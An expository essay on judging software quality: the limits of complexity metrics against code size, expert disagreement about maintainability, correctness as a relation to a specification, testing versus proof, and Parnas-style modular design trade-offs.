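Evidence could settle much of this. If complexity is one real attribute, its indicators should correlate more strongly with one another than with measures of something else, such as length, and the pattern should be similar across programming languages and teams. The combined estimate should predict how long changes take in projects not used to build the model, and the indicators should all fall when programmers simplify a piece of code. But if deep nesting delays newcomers and not people who know the code,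 while unhelpful names do the reverse, a single estimate would hide the difference, and it would be better to report the parts separately. The answer may well differ between attributes. Reliability looks like a hard case for Tempero and Ralph because it depends so much on who is using the program.

Correlation between the indicators would not be enough to show that they measure quality. Factor analysis can find a common factor in any set of numbers that rise together, and nesting, branching and complex conditions all tend to increase as code gets longer. Their common factor might be little more than the number of lines.

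### How much metrics add to counting lines

El Emam and colleagues use invented figures to show how class length can mislead. In their example, 91 of 110 classes that depend heavily on other classes (high coupling) are faulty, compared with 19 of 110 classes with low coupling, so coupling appears to increase the risk of faults. But it makes no difference once large and small classes are considered separately. Among the large classes, 90 of the 99 with high coupling and 10 of the 11 with low coupling are faulty, which is 91 percent in both cases. Among the small classes, the figures are 1 of 11 and 9 of 99, or 9 percent in both cases. Coupling only seemed to matter because large classes are more often faulty and also more often highly coupled.

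El Emam and colleagues then looked for this effect in a real system, a telecommunications framework with 174 classes. Its users had encountered 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each metric, they calculated the factor by which the odds of a fault changed when the metric rose by one standard deviation, with 1 meaning no change. They did this first for the metric on its own and then in a model that also included lines of code.

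| Metric | Change in odds, alone | Change in odds, with size in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class (methods that a message to it can set off) | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Coupling between object classes | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion (methods that share no data) | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Methods added to those a class inherits | 1.98 | 0.97 |

On their own, all five metrics had a statistically significant link to faults. With size in the model, none did. The journal version of this work appeared in 2001 and led many researchers to suspect that earlier studies had validated little more than the number of lines. It covers one system, however, and weighted methods per class had a correlation of 0.88 with size, so the two had few chances to come apart. (El Emam and colleagues checked whether this overlap made their estimates unstable and did not find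 a problem.)

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"*, objected to treating size as a confounding variable. A confounding variable has to come causally before the metric, but developers cannot measure the size of a class before they can measure many of these design metrics. If a tangled design leads programmers to write longer classes, and longer classes have more faults, then length is part of how the design causes faults. A researcher who controls for length therefore removes some of the effect she is looking for.

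In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) tested whether size plays this intermediate role, using seven metrics and 23 systems. It did so consistently only for coupling between object classes. For the other metrics, the result depended on the system. They advise researchers to check their own data, which seems sensible. Their results count against any general claim that metrics are merely proxies for size.

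Researchers may disagree partly because they apply metrics to different units of code. *Predicting and Evaluating Software Model Growth in the Automotive Industry* (2017) reports that Gil and Lalouche studied 26 metrics and found that the more closely a metric correlated with size, the better it estimated external features of software. But according to *Evidence is All We Need* (2024), Landman and colleagues noted that metrics give disappointing results mainly when researchers apply them to whole files and classes, and that cyclomatic complexity can predict maintenance trouble in single methods. This is plausible because a file's total complexity grows with every added method, even if each one is simple.

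Newer evidence is also mixed. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 52 metrics on 118 components of programs that use a language model while they run. They used the project's history to measure three signs of maintenance trouble in each component: how many of its elements had needed repeated repairs, how many months it had been changed in, and how many people had changed it. After they controlled for size, the average correlation of cyclomatic complexity with these signs fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The correlation for response for a class fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while the correlation for the number of places where the code calls the language model stayed at 0.38.

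Only ten of the 52 metrics remained significant on all three signs. Most of the ten count how many distinct things a programmer has to keep track of, so it seems possible to measure something about the structure of code beyond its length. One weakness is the choice of signs, because a component that many people have changed over many months may be hard to maintain, or it may be the part of the project that everyone needs.

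### Understanding code and agreeing about it

Most of these metrics are based on the theory that a complicated structure makes code harder to understand, which leads people to make mistakes. A more direct test is therefore whether metrics predict how well people understand code. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. According to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), they first found that none of the metrics accurately represented understandability. Models that combined several metrics did better but still did not capture it fully, and a later analysis with different statistical methods found significant but small correlations.

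These results are discouraging for metrics, but they don't show that understandability is unreal or impossible to measure. The experiments also had to measure understanding, and they used proxies such as people's answers to questions about the code. Someone may guess the right answer, or finish quickly because she has misunderstood the code. If a metric doesn't correlate with a proxy, either one may be a poor measure of understanding.

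The other standard of comparison is expert opinion. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020), 70 professionals rated Java classes from nine projects. They used a four-point scale to rate their agreement with five statements about each class: the code was easy to read, its meaning was clear, it was complex, it should be split into smaller pieces, and it was maintainable overall. The final dataset covers 519 classes, each with at least three valid ratings.

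Schnappinger and colleagues found that qualified people often disagree about code quality, and the organisation METR later found differences among maintainers judging AI-written code. Of 2,872 pairs of ratings for the same class, 73.4 percent differed, though a one-point difference on one of the five questions was enough to count. In 17.2 percent of the pairs, the experts differed by more than one point per question on average. Two experts gave one class nearly opposite ratings. It had both simple and complex methods, and its variable names were unclear but its documentation was good, so each expert could find evidence for their rating.

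At one company, experts differed this strongly in only 9.9 percent of cases, but Schnappinger and colleagues found no such drop in the other groups they studied. They suggest that most of the disagreement may come from personal preference, or that familiarity with an industry may matter, since an engineer who works on cars may judge insurance software differently from someone who knows insurance.

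Agreement also depends on which aspect of the code developers are judging. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) measured agreement on several aspects, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.81 on whether the code separated its functions logically, 0.80 on nesting, 0.67 on naming, and 0.53 on whether the code used familiar patterns. The last figure is not surprising, because familiarity depends on the reader. Experts therefore agree enough in many cases for a metric to be compared with their judgements, but not enough to rank all programs in one correct order.

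In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024) tested several tools against the majority opinion on 304 of these classes. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen class that the experts consider maintainable above one that they don't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best machine-learning model | 0.97 |
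| Code Health, a score from the company CodeScene | 0.95 |
| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| Average human expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's maintainability rating | 0.60 |

Tornhill founded CodeScene and Borg leads its research, so they had an interest in Code Health doing well, but hardly in finding that it did only as well as counting lines. The test's standard was what most of the programmers thought, which smooths out the quirks of a single expert, so the result doesn't show that counting lines is better than asking a programmer. The questionnaire may also have helped the line count, because it asked people whether to split the class up just before it asked for an overall verdict.

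SonarQube did poorly because its rating divides the estimated time needed to fix a file's flaws by the estimated time needed to write the file, so minor flaws have a large effect on the rating of a tiny file. One file with five lines of code got a D, on a scale from A to E, for three minor violations of the tool's rules, although the experts considered it maintainable. The rating is repeatable, since anyone who runs SonarQube on that file with the same settings will get a D, but it is close to useless as a measure of what these experts mean by maintainability.

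### Adding scores together

In 24 cases, two experts in Schnappinger and colleagues' study agreed on a class's readability, clarity, complexity and size but disagreed on its overall maintainability. They may have noticed something that the four questions left out. Or they may have seen the same things and weighted them differently, in which case better measurement of the code couldn't remove the disagreement.

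An example with two programs shows how much weights can matter. Suppose everyone accepts the following scores out of 10 for speed, ease of change and security. One evaluator gives speed a weight of 0.6 and the other two attributes 0.2 each. Another gives ease of change a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

| | Speed | Ease of change | Security | Total if speed matters most | Total if ease of change matters most |
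|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Program B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

For the first evaluator, program A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.4, and A wins by 1.4 points. For the second, B wins by a larger margin. Security makes no difference because the programs have the same score for it. A is 4 points ahead on speed and 5 points behind on ease of change, so A wins whenever the weight for speed is more than 1.25 times the weight for ease of change. The arithmetic is repeatable and the scores could be valid, but neither program determines which weights to use.

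Sums like these also assume that the scores are on interval scales, where the step from 5 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. A score for "ease of change" may well be only ordinal. If the speed scores are ordinal too, they show that A is faster than B but not by how much, and an evaluator could just as properly give A a 6 instead of a 9. The first evaluator's total for A would then drop from 7.4 to 5.6, and B would win with 6.0, although neither the programs nor the weights had changed. An overall score that adds up ordinal ratings can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for those ratings.

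Microsoft's Maintainability Index is a real formula of this kind. As Borg and colleagues give it, the index is

max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100/171),

where V is the Halstead volume (a measure of how much code there is, based on its operators and operands), C is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and ln is the natural logarithm. Raising the complexity from 4 to 13, with everything else unchanged, costs 0.23 × 9 × 100/171, or about 1.2 points out of 100. Doubling the number of lines costs about 6.6 points through L alone. The index is mostly a measure of size, although few people who see it in their programming tool would guess that from its name.

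Oman and Hagemeister, who proposed the original index in 1992, calibrated it on large projects at Hewlett-Packard, so its constants are not arbitrary. This suggests that weights can also be found from data. A company could record what slow pages, difficult changes and security leaks cost it, then choose the weights that best predict the total. Whether those weights predict the company's costs is a factual question that doesn't depend on the evaluator's taste.

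But somebody still has to decide which costs to count, for whom, and over what period. If the company counts only its own expenses, a leaked address costs it little unless the customer complains. Weights fitted to ten years of maintenance will probably favour program B, while weights fitted to the first month may favour program A.

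## Correctness: whether a program does what was specified

Nobody needs to choose weights to decide whether a program is correct. If the web shop's program charges the full price for goods worth exactly 100 euros, it breaks the owner's discount rule, and anyone who calls it correct is wrong.

In *Meanings as programs*, Meyer and Weber (2025) define correctness as a relation between a program and a specification, using only the idea of a subset. Roughly, the specification is a list of every pair of input and output that it allows. For the price of the goods, the list would include (99.99, 99.99) and (100, 90). The program is correct if it gives an answer for every input that the specification covers and all the resulting pairs are on the list, so a single wrong pair makes it incorrect.

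A specification also differs from a mere description. If a map doesn't match the city, someone should redraw the map, but if a house doesn't match the architect's plan, the builder has to fix the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Raymond Turner's phrase for this, that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing people build from it. (In practice, people also revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive or not what the client meant.)

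"Correct" therefore means little without a named specification. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, considers a specification logically equivalent to "true", which forbids nothing. Every program can be proved correct by that specification in one step.

Once the specification is fixed, a judgement of correctness can be right or wrong no matter who makes it. If two engineers disagree about whether the shop's program charges 90 euros for a 100-euro basket, at least one of them is mistaken, and they can run the program to find out which. By contrast, the experts who disagreed about whether a class was maintainable could each point to something real in the code. Correctness is the most objective part of software quality, but it is only as objective as the specification is precise. "Pages load quickly" leaves more room for argument than "pages load within 2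 seconds when 500 people are using the shop".

### Correct and reliable programs

A program is reliable if it behaves correctly under a given pattern of use. If the programmer wrote "more than 100" instead of "100 or more", the program fails only on orders of exactly 100 euros. In a shop where one order in 5,000 comes to exactly 100 euros, it gets 99.98 percent of orders right. In a shop where every fifth customer buys only a 100-euro pair of shoes, it gets 80 percent right. The program is incorrect in both shops, but much less reliable in the second.

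Many users care more about reliability than correctness. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith observes that we hope people will be reliable but never call a whole person "correct". He adds that most programs come into use because they have worked well enough for long enough where people need them, not because anyone proved anything about them.

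In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) uses the example of a circuit that multiplies two numbers to explain why correctness is needed. The circuit will carry out a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life. But nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every possible multiplication to be right.

### What a test establishes

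Testers call the source of a test's expected result an oracle. For the discount, the oracle might be the owner's rule worked out by hand, an older version of the program, or a person looking at the screen. A test shows only whether the program's output matched the expected result for one input, on one occasion, and the oracle that supplied that result can be wrong.

Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years.

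Faster computers have made it feasible to test every pair in this example. At a billion multiplications per second, 2⁵⁴ pairs take about seven months. But programs now also use larger numbers. A function that takes two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers that each tried a billion combinations per second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all.

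The "never" in Dijkstra's remark is too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if there are few enough. Tests can also support conclusions about reliability. If one order in 1,000 went wrong, the chance that 3,000 orders picked at random would all come out right would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5 percent. A shop whose program passes such a test has fair evidence that fewer than one order in 1,000 will go wrong, as long as future orders are similar.

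Testers can't safely assume that similar inputs will give similar results. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, contrasts software with cars. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. A car that behaved like software could drive beautifully and still explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### What a proof establishes

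A proof can cover every input because it is about the program's text and doesn't depend on running it. One of Dijkstra's examples is a program that finds the remainder when a is divided by d, using only doubling, halving and subtraction. It keeps two numbers, r and t, which start out equal to a and d respectively.

1. As long as t is no larger than r, double t.
2. As long as t is not equal to d, halve t, and then subtract t from r if t is no larger than r.

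If a is 100 and d is 7, t doubles from 7 to 14, 28, 56 and then 112. The program then halves t to 56 and subtracts it, leaving 44. Subtracting 28 leaves 16, and subtracting 14 leaves 2. When t is 7, it is too large to subtract, so the program stops with r = 2. This is correct because 100 = 14 × 7 + 2.

To show that the program works for every a ≥ 0 and d > 0, Dijkstra looks for facts that stay true after each round of step 2. One is that 0 ≤ r < t. This holds when step 2 begins. Each round halves t, which leaves r less than 2t, and then subtracts t from r if r is at least t, so 0 ≤ r < t holds again. Another is that a − r is a multiple of d. This stays true because t is always d times a power of two, so the program only subtracts multiples of d. The halvings undo the doublings until t equals d. At that point 0 ≤ r < d and r differs from a by a multiple of d, so r is the remainder.

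The argument does not use the specific values 100 or 7, so it also covers all the inputs that nobody will ever try. It assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to 2a, as Dijkstra notes. On a machine that can't store numbers that large, the doubling may go wrong and the proof no longer applies.

Programmers who prove properties of programs still test them. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about bugs in his code, because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Paulson asked a colleague what remains to be tested in seL4, the core (or kernel) of an operating system, whose functions all have proofs. The colleague's list included code that the proofs assume to be correct, configurations that they don't cover, speed, and whether the kernel offers other programs the functions its designers intended. Researchers have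 also found bugs in CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run), but these were in parts that nobody had verified. Paulson takes this as evidence that bugs don't turn up in verified code. Evidence from a few carefully built systems can't establish this in general, but it is what one would expect if the proofs rule out the bugs they are meant to.

### Rice's theorem

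Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, another message on the same mailing list, recalls being told several times that the halting problem makes it impossible to prove software correct. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends his result to every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

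No checker can tell, for every program, whether it always outputs the square of its input, an example from pron's *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*. If a checker could, we could use it to find out whether any program Q ever stops. We would write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then outputs the square of its own input. The new program squares every input if Q stops and outputs nothing if Q runs forever, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

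The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, as Dijkstra did. According to the LessWrong article *Rice's theorem*, a procedure may still settle the question for a large class of programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. A programmer can also write the proof and have a computer check it, which is easier than having a computer find one.

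Despite the theorem, correctness is still a matter of fact rather than opinion. A program either squares all its inputs or doesn't, even if nobody ever finds out which.

### Between wishes, specifications and tests

A program can pass every test and still disappoint the person who asked for it, because what people want, what they specify and what they test can all differ.

Smith shows how a specification can differ from what its author wants. A programmer wants to split numbers into factors, so she specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Then she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. She forbids 1 as a factor, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Both programs were correct, since each did what was specified. If she also forbids negative numbers, no program can meet the specification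 for 13 or any other prime, so she has to decide what the program should do with primes.

Tests can also miss part of a specification. Suppose the web shop's programmer wrongly caps the discount at 20 euros. Her code passes the three tests for baskets of 99.99, 100 and 200 euros, because 10 percent of 200 is exactly 20. But a customer who buys goods for 300 euros pays 280 instead of 270. An attempt to prove the code correct would expose the mistake, since the proof would fail for every basket above 200 euros.

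Finally, tests can require something that nobody wanted or specified. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, reports that some tests for coding tasks require output with typos, so a program that spells the words correctly fails them.

### A correct command that destroyed people's work

Users of the Gutenberg word processor who typed "DS" to delete a sentence erased the whole screen instead. This case is harder to judge because the command worked as the manual described. Kaner and Bond ask whether losing text this way is a failure and leave the question open.

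The program was correct according to the manual. A tester who used the manual as her oracle would type "DS", see an empty screen and record a pass. The user who had just lost an afternoon's equations considered the same result a failure. The two could agree about everything that happened on the screen and disagree only about what should have happened.

The objection that a manual isn't a specification has little force here because the designers had chosen the command's behaviour. It is a good objection to many manuals, because if the author simply tried out the commands and wrote down what they did, the program's agreement with the manual shows only that the author was observant.

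A better reply is that the designers chose badly. The letter S meant "sentence" in one command and "screen" in another, and a program that can destroy hours of work with two keystrokes ought to have an undo command. Those are strong reasons to prefer a different specification, under which the program was incorrect. They concern users and their work, so testing or proving the program against the old specification would not have revealed them.

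Kaner and Bond doubt that a specification can capture everything users want, and ask what it would cost to write one that did. Smith imagines a buyer ordering refrigerators from a supplier. The buyer specifies the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but doesn't think to rule out a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings things across the room when the door opens. The specification may also be too strict. If a customer puts a toaster inside and switches it on, the temperature will rise above the limit, though nothing is wrong with the refrigerator.

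### The dispute over program verification

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science, arguing that all the consequences of executing a program could, in principle, be deduced from its text. Ten years later, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis replied that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians have read it and looked for mistakes, and that nobody would do this for long, boring proofs about programs. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed with them and could not recall a case where a proof of correctness would have been useful.

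The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee how a program will perform.
2. Deductive proof can guarantee conclusions about abstract things, such as algorithms.
3. A program that runs on a computer is part of a physical process, and we can learn about physical processes only from experience, which never gives certainty.
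4. Therefore, program verification cannot do what it is for.

The journal printed an angry letter from ten computer scientists under the title *Editorial Process Verification*. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied premise 1, saying that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had in effect promised one. He also denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

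Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. John McCarthy, a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and program verification, was one such person. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, he says the goal of verification is to eliminate the need to test programs on individual cases. But he also lists ways a verified program can go wrong: the machine may break, its manual may describe it inaccurately, the compiler or the proof checker may have mistakes, or the specification may not be what the customer wanted.

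Other critics attacked the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who denies this would have to reject physics too. The logician Jon Barwise took a similar view in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He argued that theorems about a mathematical model of a computer hold for the real one as far as the model fits, and that models of computers fit unusually well because people built the computers and understand them.

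Much of the dispute is about what Hoare meant. The mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right that proof is impossible if it means the physical surroundings, but if it means the model, proof is possible and only as useful as the model is accurate. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle later proposed calling the mathematical object a "program" and the thing that runs "code", which would remove some of the confusion.

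Fetzer seems to be right that a proof can't make us certain what a machine will do, but wrong about how much that matters. Engineers have no deductive guarantee that a bridge will stand up either, and they still calculate the loads. The lack of certainty is also a poor reason to prefer testing, because a test result doesn't guarantee what the machine will do later.

### Whose specification

Smith's objection is more serious for judging whether a program is good. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, but its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers hadn't thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification as well. A proof shows that two descriptions, the program and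 the specification, are consistent with each other, but not that either fits the world. He wanted computer scientists to call what a proof shows "relative consistency" and give up the word "correctness" altogether.

That goes too far if everyone remembers that correctness is a relation to a specification. Smith himself thinks attempts at proof are very useful because they force people to spell out their assumptions. Specifications can also cover more of the world than his example suggests. McCarthy describes a program that directs aircraft as they land. One specification could require it to clear a plane for landing only when the previous one has left the runway, and a programmer can prove from the program's text that it meets this requirement. Another could require that the planes land safely. Proving this would require a theory of how sensors, pilots and aircraft behave, and the proof would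 be only as reliable as the theory.

The choice between such specifications again depends on the evaluator's criteria. The web shop's owner, for example, forgot about customers with vouchers. She may want them to get only the larger of the two reductions, while customers who read the advertisement expect both. A programmer could write a specification for each rule and a correct program for each specification. The proofs of correctness would be equally good, so the owner could not use them to choose between the programs.

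This leaves less room for disagreement than it might seem. Whether a specification captures what the owner wants is a question of fact that she can usually answer, though perhaps only after seeing a case she hadn't considered. Hardly anyone would accept a specification in which 2 euros plus 2 euros equals 5 euros. The shop may also have to honour something it promised customers in an advertisement.

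But somebody still has to decide whose wishes count. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the president thinks this requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks that requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers then ask for radar monitoring, and eventually a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a wire. The technician can prove that the program does this, but not that it will help to keep the peace.

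## Design quality: how easily a program can be changed

The web shop's owner can't tell from a program's correctness how hard it will be to change. Version B of the discount code is correct but poorly designed, because it repeats the rule in four places. If a programmer writes version A but types "more than 100" instead of "100 or more", the program is incorrect, but it is still well designed and the mistake takes seconds to fix.

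The two qualities are connected over time, because a programmer can make a mistake with every edit, and the structure of the code affects how many edits she needs. Suppose she overlooks any given place that needs editing one time in 20. When the threshold changes, she gets version A wrong 5 percent of the time. In version B, the chance that she misses at least one of the four places is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. (This treats the four places as independent. Someone who searches the code for "100" may well find them all.)

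Studies of real code give a more mixed picture of repetition. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) reviews several. In two Java projects, only 36 percent of the repeated code needed the same change everywhere. In another study, copies that programmers had changed inconsistently contained more faults than average code in Java and C# systems, but not in a system written in COBOL, an older business language.

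Repeated code is a code smell, a feature that suggests a design problem. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* (2017) reports that, across 395 releases of 30 open-source projects, classes with smells changed more often and had more faults than classes without them. This is consistent with poor structure causing later faults, but doesn't prove it. Class size may explain part of the link, and programmers who keep changing a class have more chances to add both smells and faults.

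### Parnas's two designs for one index

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the classic demonstration that structure matters, using two designs for the same small program. The program produces an index that lets people look up a line of text by any of its words. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. Then it prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. The title "fixing old clocks" also appears as "old clocks fixing" and "clocks fixing old", so a reader who remembers only the word "clocks" can find it under C.

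Parnas divides the work into modules, pieces that different people can take responsibility for. The conventional division follows the steps of the process. One module reads the lines into memory, a second makes the shifted lines, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. They all work directly on the same tables in memory.

In his alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. He adds a line storage module, and only its code depends on how the text is held in memory. Other modules call a function to get, for example, the third letter of a word. Similarly, only the shifting module's code depends on whether the shifted lines are stored or worked out on demand, and only the sorting module's code depends on when the sorting happens.

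Both designs work, and Parnas notes that they could even become identical machine code. They differ in the form that people read and edit. He then lists five decisions that are likely to change.

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit if modules follow steps | Modules to edit if modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | All 5 | 1 (line storage) |
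| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All 5 | 1 (line storage) |
| Making an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | 3 (shifting, sorting, printing) | 1 (shifting) |
| Sorting the whole list before printing starts | At least 2 (sorting, printing) | 1 (sorting) |

Parnas's count of "all 5" may be slightly too high, since the module that runs the others hardly touches the text, but the contrast is still large. He advises beginning a design by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then building a module around each one.

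He acknowledges that his preferred design would usually run more slowly, because the modules keep calling one another, unless programmers had a tool that copied the called code into place. He also admits that he was wrong to specify the order in which the shifting module must supply its lines, since this needlessly prevented anyone from writing a version that produced them in alphabetical order straight away. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so he asks readers to imagine that it is large enough for the choice of design to matter.

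### Four designs and no overall winner

Everything on Parnas's list concerns how the program takes in its data or works internally, and none of it adds a new function. In *An Introduction to Software Architecture*, Garlan and Shaw compare four designs for the same index and also consider new functions, performance and whether other programs could reuse the parts.

Two of the designs are Parnas's. In a third, called implicit invocation, modules start automatically when data changes. A new line starts the shifting module, and its results start the sorting module. In the fourth, each module passes its complete output to the next through a "pipe". Garlan and Shaw give each design a plus or a minus on five considerations.

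| Consideration | Shared tables (modules follow steps) | Hidden decisions | Implicit invocation | Pipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the method of processing | − | − | + | + |
| Changing how the program stores data | − | + | − | − |
| Adding functions | + | − | + | + |
| Performance | + | + | − | − |
| Reuse | − | + | − | + |

Of the four designs, the one Parnas favoured is the best if the owner expects to change how the index stores its text, but it is the only one with a minus rating if she expects to add features.

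In this table, pipes have every plus that implicit invocation has and one more, so they are the better choice whatever weights an evaluator uses. But Garlan and Shaw write that pipes make it virtually impossible to let a user delete a line interactively, because the program keeps no lasting store of lines to delete from. The plus that pipes get for adding functions applies to requests such as leaving out entries that begin with words like "a" or "and", which a programmer can meet by inserting another module into the pipeline. An owner who expects requests for interactive editing should ignore that plus.

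Even Garlan and Shaw judge the shared-table design inconsistently. They describe it as hard to extend with new functions, but in their comparison table they call adding a processing component relatively easy. They offer the table only as an approximation, and they may have had different additions in mind each time.

### The forecast inside a design verdict

Judging one design to be better than another therefore involves predicting what people will want to change. The total time a design takes is roughly the time to build it plus, for each kind of change, the number of times it happens multiplied by how long it takes in that design. Suppose version A of the discount code takes 60 minutes to write and version B takes 40. Changing the threshold takes 5 minutes in A and 20 in B. After n changes, A has taken 60 + 5n minutes and B has taken 40 + 20n. B takes less time overall if the threshold changes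 at most once, and A takes less if it changes two or more times.

This makes design judgements uncertain, but not a matter of taste. If a programmer prefers A because she expects the owner to change the threshold every few months, what the owner does over the next two years can prove her wrong. She can also check the project's history to see what people have changed so far.

Code can be easy to understand today, and Parnas lists this as a separate benefit. Its value still depends on someone needing to read the code later, because people mostly read code to change it, find a fault in it or check it. Predicting that someone will need to read the code is much safer than making a guess about the discount threshold.

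Programmers often call poor structure technical debt. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for choices that save time in the short term but can make future changes harder or impossible. The principal is the work of repairing the structure, and the interest is the extra work each change takes until someone repairs it. If it takes 30 minutes to rewrite version B as version A, the principal is 30 minutes and the interest is 15 minutes per threshold change. The rewrite saves time overall if the owner will change the threshold more than twice.

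The comparison with a loan is partly misleading, because a bank charges interest every month, while version B creates extra work only when somebody changes the rule. If the discount ends, the shop never has to repair the code. The definition of technical debt as an "actual or contingent liability" allows for this. The repair time that SonarQube estimates is the principal. No tool can calculate the interest from the code, because it depends on requests that nobody has made yet.

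### Choosing the scenarios before judging the design

Evaluators can at least agree on the forecast before they judge a design by it. A well-known procedure for this is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Software architecture in practice* (Bass, Clements and Kazman, 2003) has a chapter on it.

1. Managers explain what the system is for, and its architects present the design.
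2. The participants replace vague aims such as "easy to change" with scenarios, each of which names an event and the response they want.
3. They rank the scenarios by how important they are and how hard they look to achieve.
4. The evaluators trace the highest-ranked scenarios through the design and record where it is at risk of failing.
5. A larger group, including users and maintainers, proposes more scenarios and votes on them, and the evaluators trace the winners too.

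For the web shop, one scenario might be that the owner changes the threshold and a single programmer has the new rule live within an hour. Evaluators also look for trade-off points, which are decisions that help one quality and harm another. In Parnas's line storage module, for example, hiding the text behind function calls makes the storage easy to change but slows the program.

The order of the steps matters because an architect who chooses the scenarios after finishing a design can pick changes that the design handles well. Parnas could be accused of this, since he presented his list of changes together with the design that passed. ATAM makes this harder, but it can't ensure that the forecast is right, and the ranking still depends on who votes.

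### What happens when people change the code

Few researchers have measured how long people take to change well and badly structured code, because the comparison requires several programs that do the same thing. Sjøberg and colleagues used four web-based information systems that different companies had built in Java to the same requirements. The systems ranged from 4,983 to 26,679 lines. After two years of use, they needed changes. Six professional developers each carried out three maintenance tasks on one system and repeated them on another, while a plug-in recorded how long they spent in each file.

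Sjøberg and colleagues counted 12 kinds of code smell in the files, such as the "God Class", a class that does far too much. After they adjusted for file size and the number of times the developer revised the file, none of the 12 was significantly linked to more effort, and one was linked to less. File size and the number of revisions accounted for almost all of the variation their model explained. The researchers suggest that writing less code may be more useful than removing smells.

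This is strong evidence against the idea that a smelly file takes longer to edit than a clean one of the same length. It is weaker evidence about design as a whole, for two reasons. First, if tangled code makes programmers revise a file repeatedly, adjusting for revisions removes some of the extra work it causes from the comparison. Evanco raised a similar objection to adjusting for class size. Second, the analysis compared files rather than whole changes. In code with the smell called "shotgun surgery", a single change requires small edits in many places. A programmer who spends ten minutes in each of four files has spent 40 minutes on a change that might have taken ten, even though no single file took long. A file-by-file comparison can easily miss this extra work, which Parnas counted.

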